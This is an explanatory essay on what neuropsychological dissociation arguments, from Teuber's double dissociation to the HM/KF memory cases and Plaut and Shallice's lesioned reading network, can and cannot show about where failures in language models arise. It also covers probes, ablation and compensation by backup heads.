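# What dissociation arguments can and cannot show about where language model failures arise

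## What a dissociation argument claims and what it assumes

A dissociation is a pattern in which one ability fails while another still works. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have long used such patterns to argue that the mind has separate parts. Researchers now make the same kind of argument about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

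In a typical dissociation argument, researchers find a pattern of activity inside a model that lets them predict whether a statement is true. They then change the model, for example by compressing it or training it further, and its answers get worse while the pattern stays as easy to read as before. They may conclude that the model's knowledge is intact and that the fault lies somewhere between the knowledge and the answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) draws roughly this lesson from earlier studies by Azaria and Mitchell, Orgad and colleagues, and Gekhman and colleagues, arguing that producing text can act as a "lossy channel" for information the model holds inside. Neuropsychologists have argued for some seventy years about when a dissociation supports this kind of conclusion about where a fault lies.

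In an association, damage impairs performance on two tasks together. In a single dissociation, it impairs performance on task A but not task B. A double dissociation combines two opposite single dissociations, with one patient failing only A and another failing only B. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, give the prototypical example of a double dissociation. Patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, and patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

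Neuropsychologists trust double dissociations most. An association may occur only because one injury damaged two separate systems that are close together in the brain. If task A is harder than task B, a weakened system may fail at A first, which could be all that a single dissociation reflects.

### Teuber's argument

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955, while discussing what the temporal lobes do. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. In Martin Davies's reconstruction of the argument (*Double Dissociation*, 2010), this finding raises two questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the other. The localization question is whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes and on no other area. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes serve visual discrimination and no other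 function.

Teuber took seriously the doubts of Karl Lashley, whose work on rats gave good reason for caution. Lashley's rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to one region, the area striata. They lost a maze habit after injury to that region or to any other of equal size, so the maze habit seemed to depend on the whole cortex. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while destroying as much as 50% did not disturb a simpler one. Anyone who examined only a rat with a 30% lesion would therefore see a clean single dissociation between the two maze tasks, even though they do not depend on separate areas.

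Teuber's argument deals with this danger step by step. Patient A has a temporal-lobe lesion and fails at visual discrimination but can still tell things apart by touch. The visual failure is evidence that vision depends on an area that includes the lesion site, but not yet that touch depends on a different area. Both abilities may rely on the temporal lobes, with vision more vulnerable to damage, like the complex-maze habit. Teuber called this possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

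A second patient, B, has a lesion elsewhere and fails at touch but not at vision. B's success with vision is evidence that the area vision depends on does not include the site of B's lesion. B's failure with touch is evidence that touch is not simply less vulnerable to damage than vision. Together, the two patients suggest that vision depends on an area, including the site of A's lesion, that touch does not need, and that touch depends on an area, including the site of B's lesion, that vision does not need.

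This supports localization more strongly than dedication. Teuber had no evidence on whether the temporal lobes also help distinguish sound patterns, so the area needed for vision but not for touch might also be used for hearing.

Teuber spoke of "conclusive proof", which was too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 of the "logical insufficiency" of the inference, and in 1989 called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Ramminger and colleagues trace an older objection to the physician Kurt Goldstein, who saw the brain as a network. If a function depends on an extended system, damage to any part of the system can disrupt it, just as cutting the fuel line stops a car, so we cannot infer from the disruption that the function resides in the damaged part.

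### From places in the brain to components of the mind

From the 1960s, researchers in a new programme, cognitive neuropsychology, used Teuber's pattern to study how the mind processes information, regardless of which brain tissue is involved. They still required two patients with opposite failures, but the lesions no longer had to be in different sites. Where Teuber inferred separate places in the brain, cognitive neuropsychologists infer separate components of the mind, or modules, each of which makes a partly independent contribution and can in principle be damaged alone. Two modules might still be intermingled in the same tissue.

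The location of a fault can mean a part of the network or a step in the processing. Someone who says that a language model fails at expression and not at knowledge may mean that the fault is in certain layers of the network, or only that it is in some step, wherever the network carries it out.

Davies lists three assumptions behind the practice. The first, modularity, is that the normal system consists of somewhat independent components, since otherwise nothing could be damaged separately. The second, subtractivity, is that damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones, so what a patient does reflects the normal system with some components missing or impaired. The third, universality, is that all normal people have the same arrangement of components. A double dissociation needs universality because it combines results from two people, and their injuries are evidence about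 one system only if both had the same system beforehand.

Other lists of assumptions are slightly longer. Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviews four that Alfonso Caramazza proposed in the 1980s: fractionation (roughly, that damage can be selective), modularity, transparency (another name for subtractivity) and universality. Coltheart concludes that all four are still defensible for people.

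### An inference to the best explanation

A double dissociation does not by itself prove that two abilities depend on separate modules, although some critics have described cognitive neuropsychology as resting on a rule that it does. Tim Shallice pointed out in 1988 that two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a perfect double dissociation. One sees at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other the reverse. Yet the cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous map, and nobody would call them separate modules.

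Davies replies that the field never needed the rule. It is hard to find a neuropsychologist who clearly asserts it, and no science deduces its theories from its data, because a theory must go beyond the data to explain them. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which researchers list the live candidates and pick the one that is most probable given all the evidence and would explain the most if true. A double dissociation can only strengthen or weaken the case for one candidate relative to the others.

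A toy case of Davies's puts numbers on the shift. Imagine a brain with two locations and two theories about it. On theory T1 one system performs both tasks, and on theory T2 each task has its own system. Bayes' theorem tells us how far a double dissociation should move the odds on T2 against T1:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a double dissociation if T2 is true, divided by the probability of seeing one if T1 is true. Davies supposes that the probability on T1 is 0.001. On T2, it depends on how the two systems are arranged in the brain. If both spread over the whole cortex, the probability is again 0.001. If each has its own location, it is 0.1 for patients with lesions in different locations and zero for patients with lesions in the same one. If the two arrangements are equally likely, and the patients' lesions are equally likely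 to be in the same location or different ones, the probability on T2 is 0.0255 and the likelihood ratio is 25.5.

Learning that the two lesions are in different places raises the ratio to 50.5. Lesion sites are therefore still evidence about the mind, although the newer definition leaves them out. But this support disappears if the two systems are as likely to have swapped places between the patients as to have stayed in the same places. Even a large ratio may not settle the matter, since someone who started at a hundred to one against T2 would still be at about four to one against it after a ratio of 25.5.

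The cognitive scientist Nick Chater is more sceptical in tone, and denies that double dissociation can "as an abstract principle" reliably uncover cognitive structure. Chater advises weighing each pattern on its merits, alongside the other evidence. In practice, this is close to Davies's position. They differ mostly over how much credit the method deserves as evidence short of proof.

### What researchers measure inside a language model

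A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons, which transforms the list. Heads and neurons add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers the network computes for a particular text are called activations. They change with the text, while the weights, which determine how each layer computes, are fixed after training.

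At the end, the model converts the running total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It is more likely to output a token with a higher logit. Researchers often compare the logits of just two tokens. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" to get the logit margin. Damage can shrink this margin a good deal, but the model still gives the right name a higher logit as long as the margin stays above zero.

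A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to represent something. It is often a direction, which is a fixed set of weights for summing the activations. The weighted sum might, for example, be high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe, a small classifier, on the activations for labelled examples and then testing it on new ones.

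A common measure of a probe's performance is AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Five true and five false statements make 25 true-false pairs, and a probe that scores the true statement higher in 24 of them has an AUC of 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC depends only on ranking, raising every score by the same amount would not change it, even if all the scores then fell on the "true" side of the decision threshold. A high AUC shows only that an outside observer can decode the property, not that the model uses it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.964 on a model that answered yes on all 1,703 trials.

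Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. The researcher replaces the output of a head or neuron with zero, its average, or its value on other text, and looks at what the model then fails to do.

### Whether the assumptions hold for a trained network

Ordinary language models aren't built with modules for grammar or arithmetic, so experiments have to establish whether modules emerge. The best evidence that they do comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which studied six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activations with ones from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of a different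 kind. Damaging language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning, while damaging physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The reasoning neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so layer position mostly doesn't separate these components.

Other divisions show no such separation. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) searched three smaller models for neurons that serve one academic subject area, such as biomedicine. None of the 939,008 neurons passed their threshold for selectivity, although a probe could identify the subject area from the activations more than 85% of the time. They did find neurons selective for languages and for computer code. Silencing the neurons selective for Chinese in one model made its predictions of Chinese text much worse but barely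 affected its predictions of English.

Even the code neurons were not dedicated to code alone, since silencing them also lowered the models' scores on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate neurons form where the training text falls into separate kinds. If so, we should not assume that a model uses separate neurons for facts and for the sentences that state them, because both appear in the same text. Neither study tested whether models separate the two.

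Subtractivity, the assumption that a damaged network works like the original minus the damaged part, can fail because the remaining components respond to the damage, even though ablation adds nothing and leaves their weights unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes three attention heads that help a model choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing all three changes the logit margin by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Gupta and colleagues found similar compensation when they deliberately used a crude method to coarsen the weights of ten such heads in a small model. The heads' direct contribution dropped by 1.70 logits, but the output margin dropped by only 0.54. Part of this compensation comes from heads that normally suppress the favoured answer and suppress it less when it has less support. Compensation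 also varies with model size. When ablation removed half a logit, the smallest model in the series recovered the entire loss, while the largest, with 12 billion parameters, still showed a loss of about 0.38.

Does the damage call a new mechanism into action? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think not. In four models that judged statements true or false, they turned the main signal down in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how much each downstream component contributed to the verdict. Within the normal range the contribution followed a straight line,

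E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the undamaged model, 0 with the signal gone, −1 with it reversed), "own" is the component's baseline and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components pull against the signal all the time, and weakening the signal merely relaxes the pull. The account is not complete, since three of the ten heads that the authors could test in the name-choosing circuit did not fit the line.

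If Ahmad and colleagues are right, subtractivity still holds in the strict sense, but a simple interpretation of lesions does not. A model may still perform a task after an ablation because the task never needed the removed component, or because other components compensated for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* suggests removing the suspected backups as well, to see whether their removal matters more than it did when the original component was intact. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) adds that ablation can put a network into states it never encountered in training, and therefore treats the result as a stress test rather than evidence of what the component normally does. Further training is a harder case because it can alter every weight and build new mechanisms, so the resulting model can't be treated as the original with parts removed.

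Universality holds perfectly between copies of the same model. A researcher can damage each copy differently and know that both started out identical, which no neurologist can know of two patients. Universality is much less secure between separately trained models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of the same design up to 50 times each from different random starting points, and matched every attention head with its nearest counterpart in the other runs. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was comparatively stable. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the features learned in two training runs match only after the whole activation space is rotated, so a truth direction from one run may not represent truth in another. A double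 dissociation is therefore weaker evidence when its two halves come from separately trained models than when they come from copies of one model.

### A measurement set against a behaviour

The opening puzzle departs from Teuber's pattern in a more basic way. Teuber compared two tasks. When Patient A picks out objects by touch, the patient uses whatever the injury spared, from the skin to the response. The puzzle compares one task, answering questions, with a measurement made by the researcher's probe. The probe recovers the information, but no behaviour of the model shows that the model can still use it.

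Researchers still use the word "dissociation" for this newer kind of comparison. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a study of a model of classical Chinese, applies it to the difference between a measure based on perplexity (how improbable the model finds a text) and how often the model expresses uncertainty. Over training, the measure rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of expressed uncertainty fluctuated between about 2% and 8%. The tracking set held three items, which is very few for establishing a trend. Even with more items, the two numbers would share no common scale for judging one ability spared and the other impaired.

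Brain imaging is the closer precedent. Henson (2006) explains that distinct patterns of brain activity under two conditions can favor one theory over another if the theories disagree about whether the conditions share a mental process. This kind of dissociation is between measurements and involves no lesion. *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022) argues that such inferences, from function to structure, are weaker than those from patients' dissociations.

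The word "steady" also needs care, because an overall measure can stay the same while its parts change. Gupta and colleagues cite a case in which compression degraded 18.7% of a model's active features even as its perplexity improved. The reverse of the puzzle also seems to occur. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) compared the internal states behind correct answers when the same question came in other wordings, contexts and languages, and found that their stability varied substantially. This again compares a measurement with a behaviour, so it does not supply the missing half of a double dissociation. To make Teuber's kind of comparison, a researcher would need a second task that draws on the same knowledge and that the model still performs, and then another change that impairs this task but not the original answers.

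## Two memory patients and the problem of unequal task difficulty

A well-known double dissociation of memory comes from two men, HM and KF. HM could keep a number in mind but formed almost no lasting new memories, while KF could learn new things but often failed to repeat even two digits.

### HM and KF

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both of HM's temporal lobes in an experimental attempt to control his severe epilepsy. The seizures became less disabling, but HM stopped forming lasting memories of events. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten or remember having eaten at all. Ten months after his family moved house, he still did not know the new address. His IQ did not fall; it was 104 before the operation and 112 after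 it. In one part of the Wechsler Memory Scale, people learn pairs of words and then supply the second word when they hear the first. HM scored zero on the hard pairs and low on the easy ones, and practice did not help.

Yet he could keep a three-figure number or two unrelated words in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him. Davies gives his digit span, the longest string of digits he could repeat immediately, as six forwards and five backwards, which counts as intact. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, report that the contrast was still present nine years after the operation, when he had an IQ of 118 but a memory quotient of only 64 on a similar scale.

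The dominant model of the 1960s could explain HM's case. In that model, new information reaches long-term memory only through a short-term store. Learning therefore requires everything that short-term memory requires, plus something else, which HM had lost.

*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes KF, who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He repeated single digits perfectly, but managed only 12 of 20 pairs, 6 of 20 strings of three and 1 of 20 strings of four. Davies writes that KF could recall only the first of two digits, which slightly overstates his impairment. On the Wechsler word pairs, however, KF scored 14.5, compared with an average of 15.72 (standard deviation 2.81) for people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven attempts, while healthy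 people needed nine on average, and two months later he recalled seven of the ten.

Trouble with hearing or speaking might have produced the same poor repetition, so Warrington and Shallice tested for both. KF listened to digits at one per second and tapped whenever he heard a particular one. He detected all 20 targets, so he could identify digits at that speed. He did not clearly improve when he pointed to printed digits instead of saying them, or when he had to report only one digit of a pair. He did much better when the experimenter spoke more slowly, getting 8 of 30 pairs right at two digits per second and 29 of 30 at one digit every two seconds. Warrington and Shallice suggest that the slower pace let long-term memory help. He also did better with print, repeating 19 of 20 pairs of digits he had read. His deficit was therefore fairly specific to short-term memory for spoken verbal material.

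If information has to pass through the short-term store to reach long-term memory, damage to that store should also impair learning. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that KF had impaired short-term memory but intact long-term memory, Tim Shallice replied that this was "theoretically impossible". Baddeley and Hitch (1974) later called the studies of KF the "most devastating evidence" against the idea that the short-term store serves as a working memory, the mental workspace for other tasks. Researchers moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store for spoken material.

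### How one system can look like two

Neither patient alone shows that there are two systems, because one task might be harder than the other, as with Lashley's two mazes. In 1988, Shallice called a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact. An example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

Suppose that a system has some resource and that damage reduces it. With less of the resource, performance on a task gets worse or stays the same. A plot of the task score against the remaining resource is called a performance/resource curve. Two tasks performed by the same system can have very different curves.

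Suppose the score on Task I stays at 95 while at least half the resource remains, then drops steeply, reaching 10 when 30% remains. The score on Task II equals the percentage of the resource that remains. Patients A and B have damage to the same system, mild in A and severe in B.

| | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 30% | 10 | 30 |

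Both tasks depend on a single system, and patient B is worse than patient A at both. But A is better at Task I than at Task II, and the reverse is true of B. This looks like a double dissociation, so someone who saw only the scores might infer two systems.

Shallice separated two patterns that are easy to confuse, which Davies labels DD1 and DD2. In DD1, which compares each patient's own two scores, A does significantly better on Task I than on Task II, and B does the reverse. In DD2, which compares the patients with each other on the same task, A does significantly better than B on Task I, and B does significantly better than A on Task II. The imaginary patients fit DD1, but they don't show the crossover that DD2 requires.

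Whatever the shapes of the curves, a single resource cannot produce a crossover in which A beats B on Task I and B beats A on Task II. One patient must have at least as much of the resource left as the other. Since more resource never lowers a score, that patient must do at least as well on both tasks, apart from measurement error.

Another advantage of DD2 is that it doesn't depend on how the tasks are scored. Suppose that the examiners mark Task II more harshly, so that the score is 100 times the square of the remaining share. A now gets 49 and B gets 9. B is no longer better at Task II than at Task I, so DD1 disappears even though the patients haven't changed. DD2 remains because it compares A and B on each task, and a change of scale doesn't affect which of them does better if it keeps the order of the scores.

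Shallice called a dissociation classical when the patient's better score is normal and the worse score is impaired. Davies points out that requiring both patients to have classical dissociations does not quite avoid the problem. Suppose the normal range on Task II starts at 70, and A scores 69 and B scores 71. A counts as impaired and B as normal, but the difference could easily be chance. If A is far better than B on Task I, both patients may have classical dissociations without a real crossover.

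HM and KF pass the stricter test. HM could repeat six digits, while KF could reliably repeat only one. But KF learned word pairs about as well as other people, and HM learned none of the hard ones. A single resource used by both tasks could not explain these results, even if one task needed more of it than the other.

### What a crossover leaves open

Ruling out a single shared resource doesn't show that each task has its own system. Davies describes a case in which both tasks use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees. Suppose Task I gets 80 of its 100 points from component M1 and 20 from M2, while Task II gets 20 from M1 and 80 from M2. A patient who has lost three quarters of M1 but none of M2 scores 40 on Task I and 85 on Task II. A patient with the opposite damage scores 85 and 40, so the scores cross over even though both tasks use both components.

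Even two components aren't necessary, since Shallice's two patients with blind spots also cross over.

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) illustrates the same difficulty with food allergies. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. We would be wrong to infer two digestive systems, because the same system digests both foods and only some subtle chemical steps differ. A researcher could still correctly infer that prawns involve something peanuts do not, but should not assume that this separate part is large.

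In another of Chater's examples, a javelin thrower and a shot-putter may get blisters on different parts of the hand, so that each can still manage the other's event. Both events use essentially the whole motor system, including the whole hand, and differ only in where the pressure falls. In a further example, a person normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, the person can't write but can pick fruit with the left. With injured legs, the person can't pick fruit but can write sitting down. This crossover comes entirely from the back-up strategies, so it doesn't show which body parts each task normally uses.

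Researchers who ablate parts of a language model have to worry about back-ups, because some attention heads make up for the loss of others. In patients, researchers can sometimes use brain imaging to check for back-ups. Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, scanned JB, a woman with a digit span of 3.4 and normal verbal long-term memory after the removal of a brain tumour. During the scans, she silently judged whether the names of letters rhymed with "B". The scans showed no remaining function in the left temporo-parietal junction, a region earlier work had linked to the short-term store for speech sounds. The main activity was in Broca's area, which healthy people also use for this task. JB therefore seems to have judged the rhymes with a surviving part of the normal system, not a replacement. The experiment didn't test how she learned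 new words, so a back-up for long-term learning remains possible.

A different objection to the comparison of HM and KF is that their tasks differed in more than how long the patients had to remember something. In the digit span test, patients immediately repeat meaningless strings in the right order. In the learning tests, they get several attempts to learn meaningful words. Ranganath and Blumenfeld, in *Doubts about double dissociations between short- and long-term memory* (2005), argue that the kind of material may explain much of the pattern. Patients with KF's type of impairment do very badly at long-term learning of spoken nonsense words, which they cannot easily remember by meaning or by sight. Their short-term and long-term memory for speech sounds are therefore both impaired, as the single-path model predicts.

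The other half of the dissociation has a similar weakness. Amnesic patients do well at short delays when the material is familiar. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes a study in which patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes recalled short words normally after delays of up to 12 seconds. But in four of the five studies Ranganath and Blumenfeld review that used unfamiliar visual objects, amnesic patients had trouble at delays as short as two to ten seconds. Some of these patients had damage beyond the inner temporal lobes, but studies of monkeys with more carefully placed lesions had similar results.

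These findings weaken the claim that one store serves short delays and another serves long ones, though they don't cast doubt on the original scores. HM and KF did have different impairments, but it is less clear that the difference is best described in terms of time. The case for two stores also has support from outside neuropsychology. Norris (2017) argues in *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* that short-term memory has to do things that merely activating long-term memories could not, such as storing several copies of the same item. Remembering a telephone number with two sevens in it requires this.

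### Reversed association

The argument from a crossover assumes that having more of a resource never makes a task harder. This is usually reasonable, but HM's results include a possible exception. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out a rule for sorting cards and then have to notice when it changes. HM made unusually few errors from sticking to the old rule. Milner and colleagues suggest that his amnesia probably helped, since he quickly forgot a method once it had stopped working. If losing memory can improve one task while harming another, two people who differ only in how much memory they have left could show a crossover.

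In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) proposed a stricter pattern, called reversed association, that deals with this possibility. They defined it as any nonmonotonic relation between performance on two tasks. To show it, a researcher needs one pair of patients or conditions where the scores on both tasks go up together, and another pair where one score goes up while the other goes down.

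If each task's score always rises, or always falls, as a process gets stronger, that process alone cannot make the two scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. The scores will always move together if both rise or both fall with the process, and in opposite directions if one rises and the other falls. A crossover shows only opposite movement, so it does not rule out a single process.

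*Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* reports data on 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a nerve tract connecting language areas. One patient named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words, while another named 28% and repeated 100%. Across the whole group, naming and repetition had a correlation of 0.73, so patients who were better at one were usually better at the other. At face value, this combination is a reversed association. Looking only at the pair can mislead, because a separate route for naming would explain the patient who named well and repeated badly, but not the correlation.

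Even a reversed association supports only a limited conclusion. Dunn and Kirsner held that it required processes that vary independently of one another. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, show with a short counterexample that it does not. Let p be the strength of one process, and let a second process be tied to it completely, with strength −p². The score on Task I is the sum of the two:

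Task I = p − p²

Strengthening either process alone would raise the Task I score. But the second process weakens as the first strengthens, so the score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on a second task, Task II, equals p, then both scores rise as p goes from 0.2 to 0.5, Task II from 0.2 to 0.5 and Task I from 0.16 to 0.25. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the Task II score keeps rising while the Task I score falls back to 0.16. Two processes that cannot vary independently can therefore produce a reversed association.

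Kadlec and van Rooij need a strong assumption to exclude every arrangement of this kind. They must assume that the two processes strengthen together and that both scores rise and fall with them. Under that assumption, an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process. Finding a reversed association is therefore useful mainly when a researcher is unsure whether more of a process helps or harms performance. A reversed association still doesn't establish where the processes are or how much machinery they share.

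### When a difference is large enough to count

Scores vary by chance, so researchers also need a rule for when a single patient's scores differ enough to count as a dissociation. The conventional rule requires one score to be impaired, for example more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy people, and the other to be normal. A patient who is 2.1 standard deviations below average on one task and 1.9 below on the other would qualify, although the two scores are almost the same.

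False dissociations are therefore easy to produce. If a patient's true ability on both tasks is exactly at the cut-off, and the measurement errors on the two tests are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score, then half the time the patient will score above the cut-off on one test and below it on the other.

John Crawford and colleagues also required the difference between the patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the differences found in healthy people. In simulations, the criteria that Crawford and P. H. Garthwaite based on this requirement produced false dissociations at rates between 1.3% and 6.7%, compared with 20.7% to 49.3% for an alternative statistical method. In *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite extended the simulations to strong dissociations, in which a patient is impaired on both tasks but much more on one.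 Their methods rarely misclassified healthy people.

Strict criteria also miss real effects. In one set of simulations, a standard test for a deficit on a single task detected a large deficit only 44% to 63% of the time. An ability that seems spared may therefore be impaired. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes dropping the requirement that the patient be clearly impaired on either task and testing only the difference between the patient's scores on the two tasks. In simulations, this found more of the real dissociations while keeping false ones rare.

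None of these criteria deals with resource artefacts, because all of them compare a patient's scores on two tasks, as DD1 does. With precise enough tests, the imaginary patients A and B could meet them. The problem still arises. *Globally famous, locally recognized*, a study of face recognition, found three people who were significantly worse at recognising famous faces than on a test of face memory, and two who were worse with famous faces than at matching faces. The paper interprets the results as consistent with partly separable abilities. But nobody in these comparisons was significantly better with famous faces, so a single weakened system would give the same results if recognising famous faces made the heaviest demands on it.

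### What one patient can refute

A single dissociation can't establish how many systems there are, but it can be strong evidence against a model that cannot produce it. Chater accepts this, despite doubting double dissociation as a general method. In phonological dyslexia, for example, people can still read most real words but have trouble with made-up ones. Some network models of reading had difficulty reproducing that pattern, which was a problem for the whole class of models whether or not anyone found a patient with the opposite impairment.

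KF's case was evidence of this kind against the single-path model. If learning requires everything that repeating digits requires, as the model holds, no injury should leave a person able to learn normally but unable to repeat digits. HM's case added little to this evidence, because the model already explained it by damage further along the path.

The argument depends on how much of the short-term store learning requires. If a string of digits needs most of the store and a pair of words needs very little, a damaged store might fail at digits and still pass words on to a healthy long-term memory. The crossover between HM and KF does not exclude this version of the single path, because the path has two stages and the two patients could have damage at different stages.

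The severity of KF's impairment is the better evidence against it. He could reliably repeat only one item, yet he learned ten spoken words at least as fast as most healthy people. A defender of the model would have to accept that a store with room for about one word is enough for normal learning, which would make the store much less important than it is in the model. JB's case is less decisive here because a span of more than three digits leaves room for a pair of words.

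## Damaged reading networks and a damaged microprocessor

When researchers infer separate modules from a double dissociation, they can check the inference in an artificial system, where every part is open to inspection, but not in a patient. They have tried the inference on small neural networks that learned to read words and on a microprocessor used in early home computers.

### A network that reads forty words

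Two patients, CAV and PW, had opposite reading difficulties. CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly but 36% of concrete ones. He failed on "milk" and "tree" but could read "applause", "evidence" and "inferior". PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. PW had deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage misread words as others with a related meaning, for example reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly everyone with deep dyslexia finds concrete words easier. KF, the man who often failed to repeat even two digits, read 73% of concrete words and 14% of abstract ones.

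CAV had more trouble reading concrete words than abstract ones, and PW had the opposite pattern. Around 1980, Warrington and Shallice proposed that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in separate places. In *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), Plaut and Shallice called this position "rather extreme" and built a network that, when damaged, produces both deficits without separate stores.

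The network's 32 input units represent a word's letters. In the direct pathway, they send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 semantic units, each of which stands for a feature of meaning such as "has legs", "made of metal" or "relates to money". The semantic units also exchange signals with 10 clean-up units, which correct errors in the meaning. A second network of similar design then turns the meaning into speech sounds.

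Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words. These formed 20 pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differ by a single letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role", so spelling could not explain a difference between the two kinds. They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 semantic features and the abstract words only 4.7, because people find it easier to think of facts about a rope than about a role. This difference in features is an assumption of the model, so the network can show what follows from it but not whether it is true of people.

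After training, the network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed between 5% and 70% of one set of connections at random, and did this 50 times for each site and severity. Two of the resulting averages show the crossover:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read | Abstract words read |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letter units to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
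| 70% of those from semantic units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage to a single resource could not produce these results, however difficult each kind of word is. But the two deficits are not equally strong. Damage to the direct pathway gave concrete words an advantage of up to 28 percentage points. Damage to the clean-up pathway made no reliable difference until at least half of the connections were gone, and then gave abstract words an advantage of 8 to 14 points.

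### Why the deficits are opposite

When the direct pathway is damaged, the semantic units receive only a rough version of a word's meaning. The clean-up units then push this pattern towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. Concrete words turn on more features than abstract words, which gives the clean-up units stronger input. Abstract words get less help from clean-up and depend more on the direct pathway, so damage to that pathway harms them more. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway removes the support that concrete words need, while the network can still read many abstract words through the direct pathway alone.

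The undamaged network gives some direct evidence for this explanation. Its clean-up units settled close to fully on or fully off for concrete words, but stayed near the halfway point for abstract words. Plaut and Shallice also predicted that if abstract words depend less on clean-up, their patterns should be better organised by meaning before clean-up begins, but they found that the patterns for concrete words were better organised throughout.

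A neuropsychologist who saw only the scores could correctly infer that the network has more than one part that can fail separately. Both pathways help to read every word, but they do different jobs, and concrete and abstract words depend on those jobs to different degrees. The natural next inference, that one part stores concrete meanings and the other abstract meanings, would therefore be wrong. Davies's imaginary case of two components that both serve two tasks has the same structure, but here training produced the unequal dependence.

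Some further details of CAV's case fit the network model. The model predicts that when a patient misreads a word as one that looks similar, the word they say will usually be of the kind they read better. In 63% of CAV's errors of this type, the word he said was more abstract than the word on the page. He also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, which suggests damage to the system for meaning and not only to reading. But damaged networks also confuse words with related meanings, and CAV did this no more often than expected by chance. Since he was the only known patient of his kind, Plaut and Shallice describe this part of their account as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

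### Opposite deficits from the same site

These results are averages over many lesions, whereas a patient has only one brain injury. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, therefore compared the effects of individual lesions of equal size. Damage to the connections from the letter units usually harmed abstract words more, and damage to the clean-up pathway usually harmed concrete words more. But damage at either site could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were randomly removed.

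This is a more serious problem for the inference than the averages are. Suppose that 100 patients all have the same amount of damage to the same pathway, and that 90 of them have more trouble with abstract words and 10 with concrete words. If researchers publish one striking case of each kind, readers will see a double dissociation even though the damage was the same. For this reason, Plaut warns against relying on studies of single patients. In Davies's terms, searching through many patients makes a double dissociation more probable if there is only one system, and so lowers the likelihood ratio.

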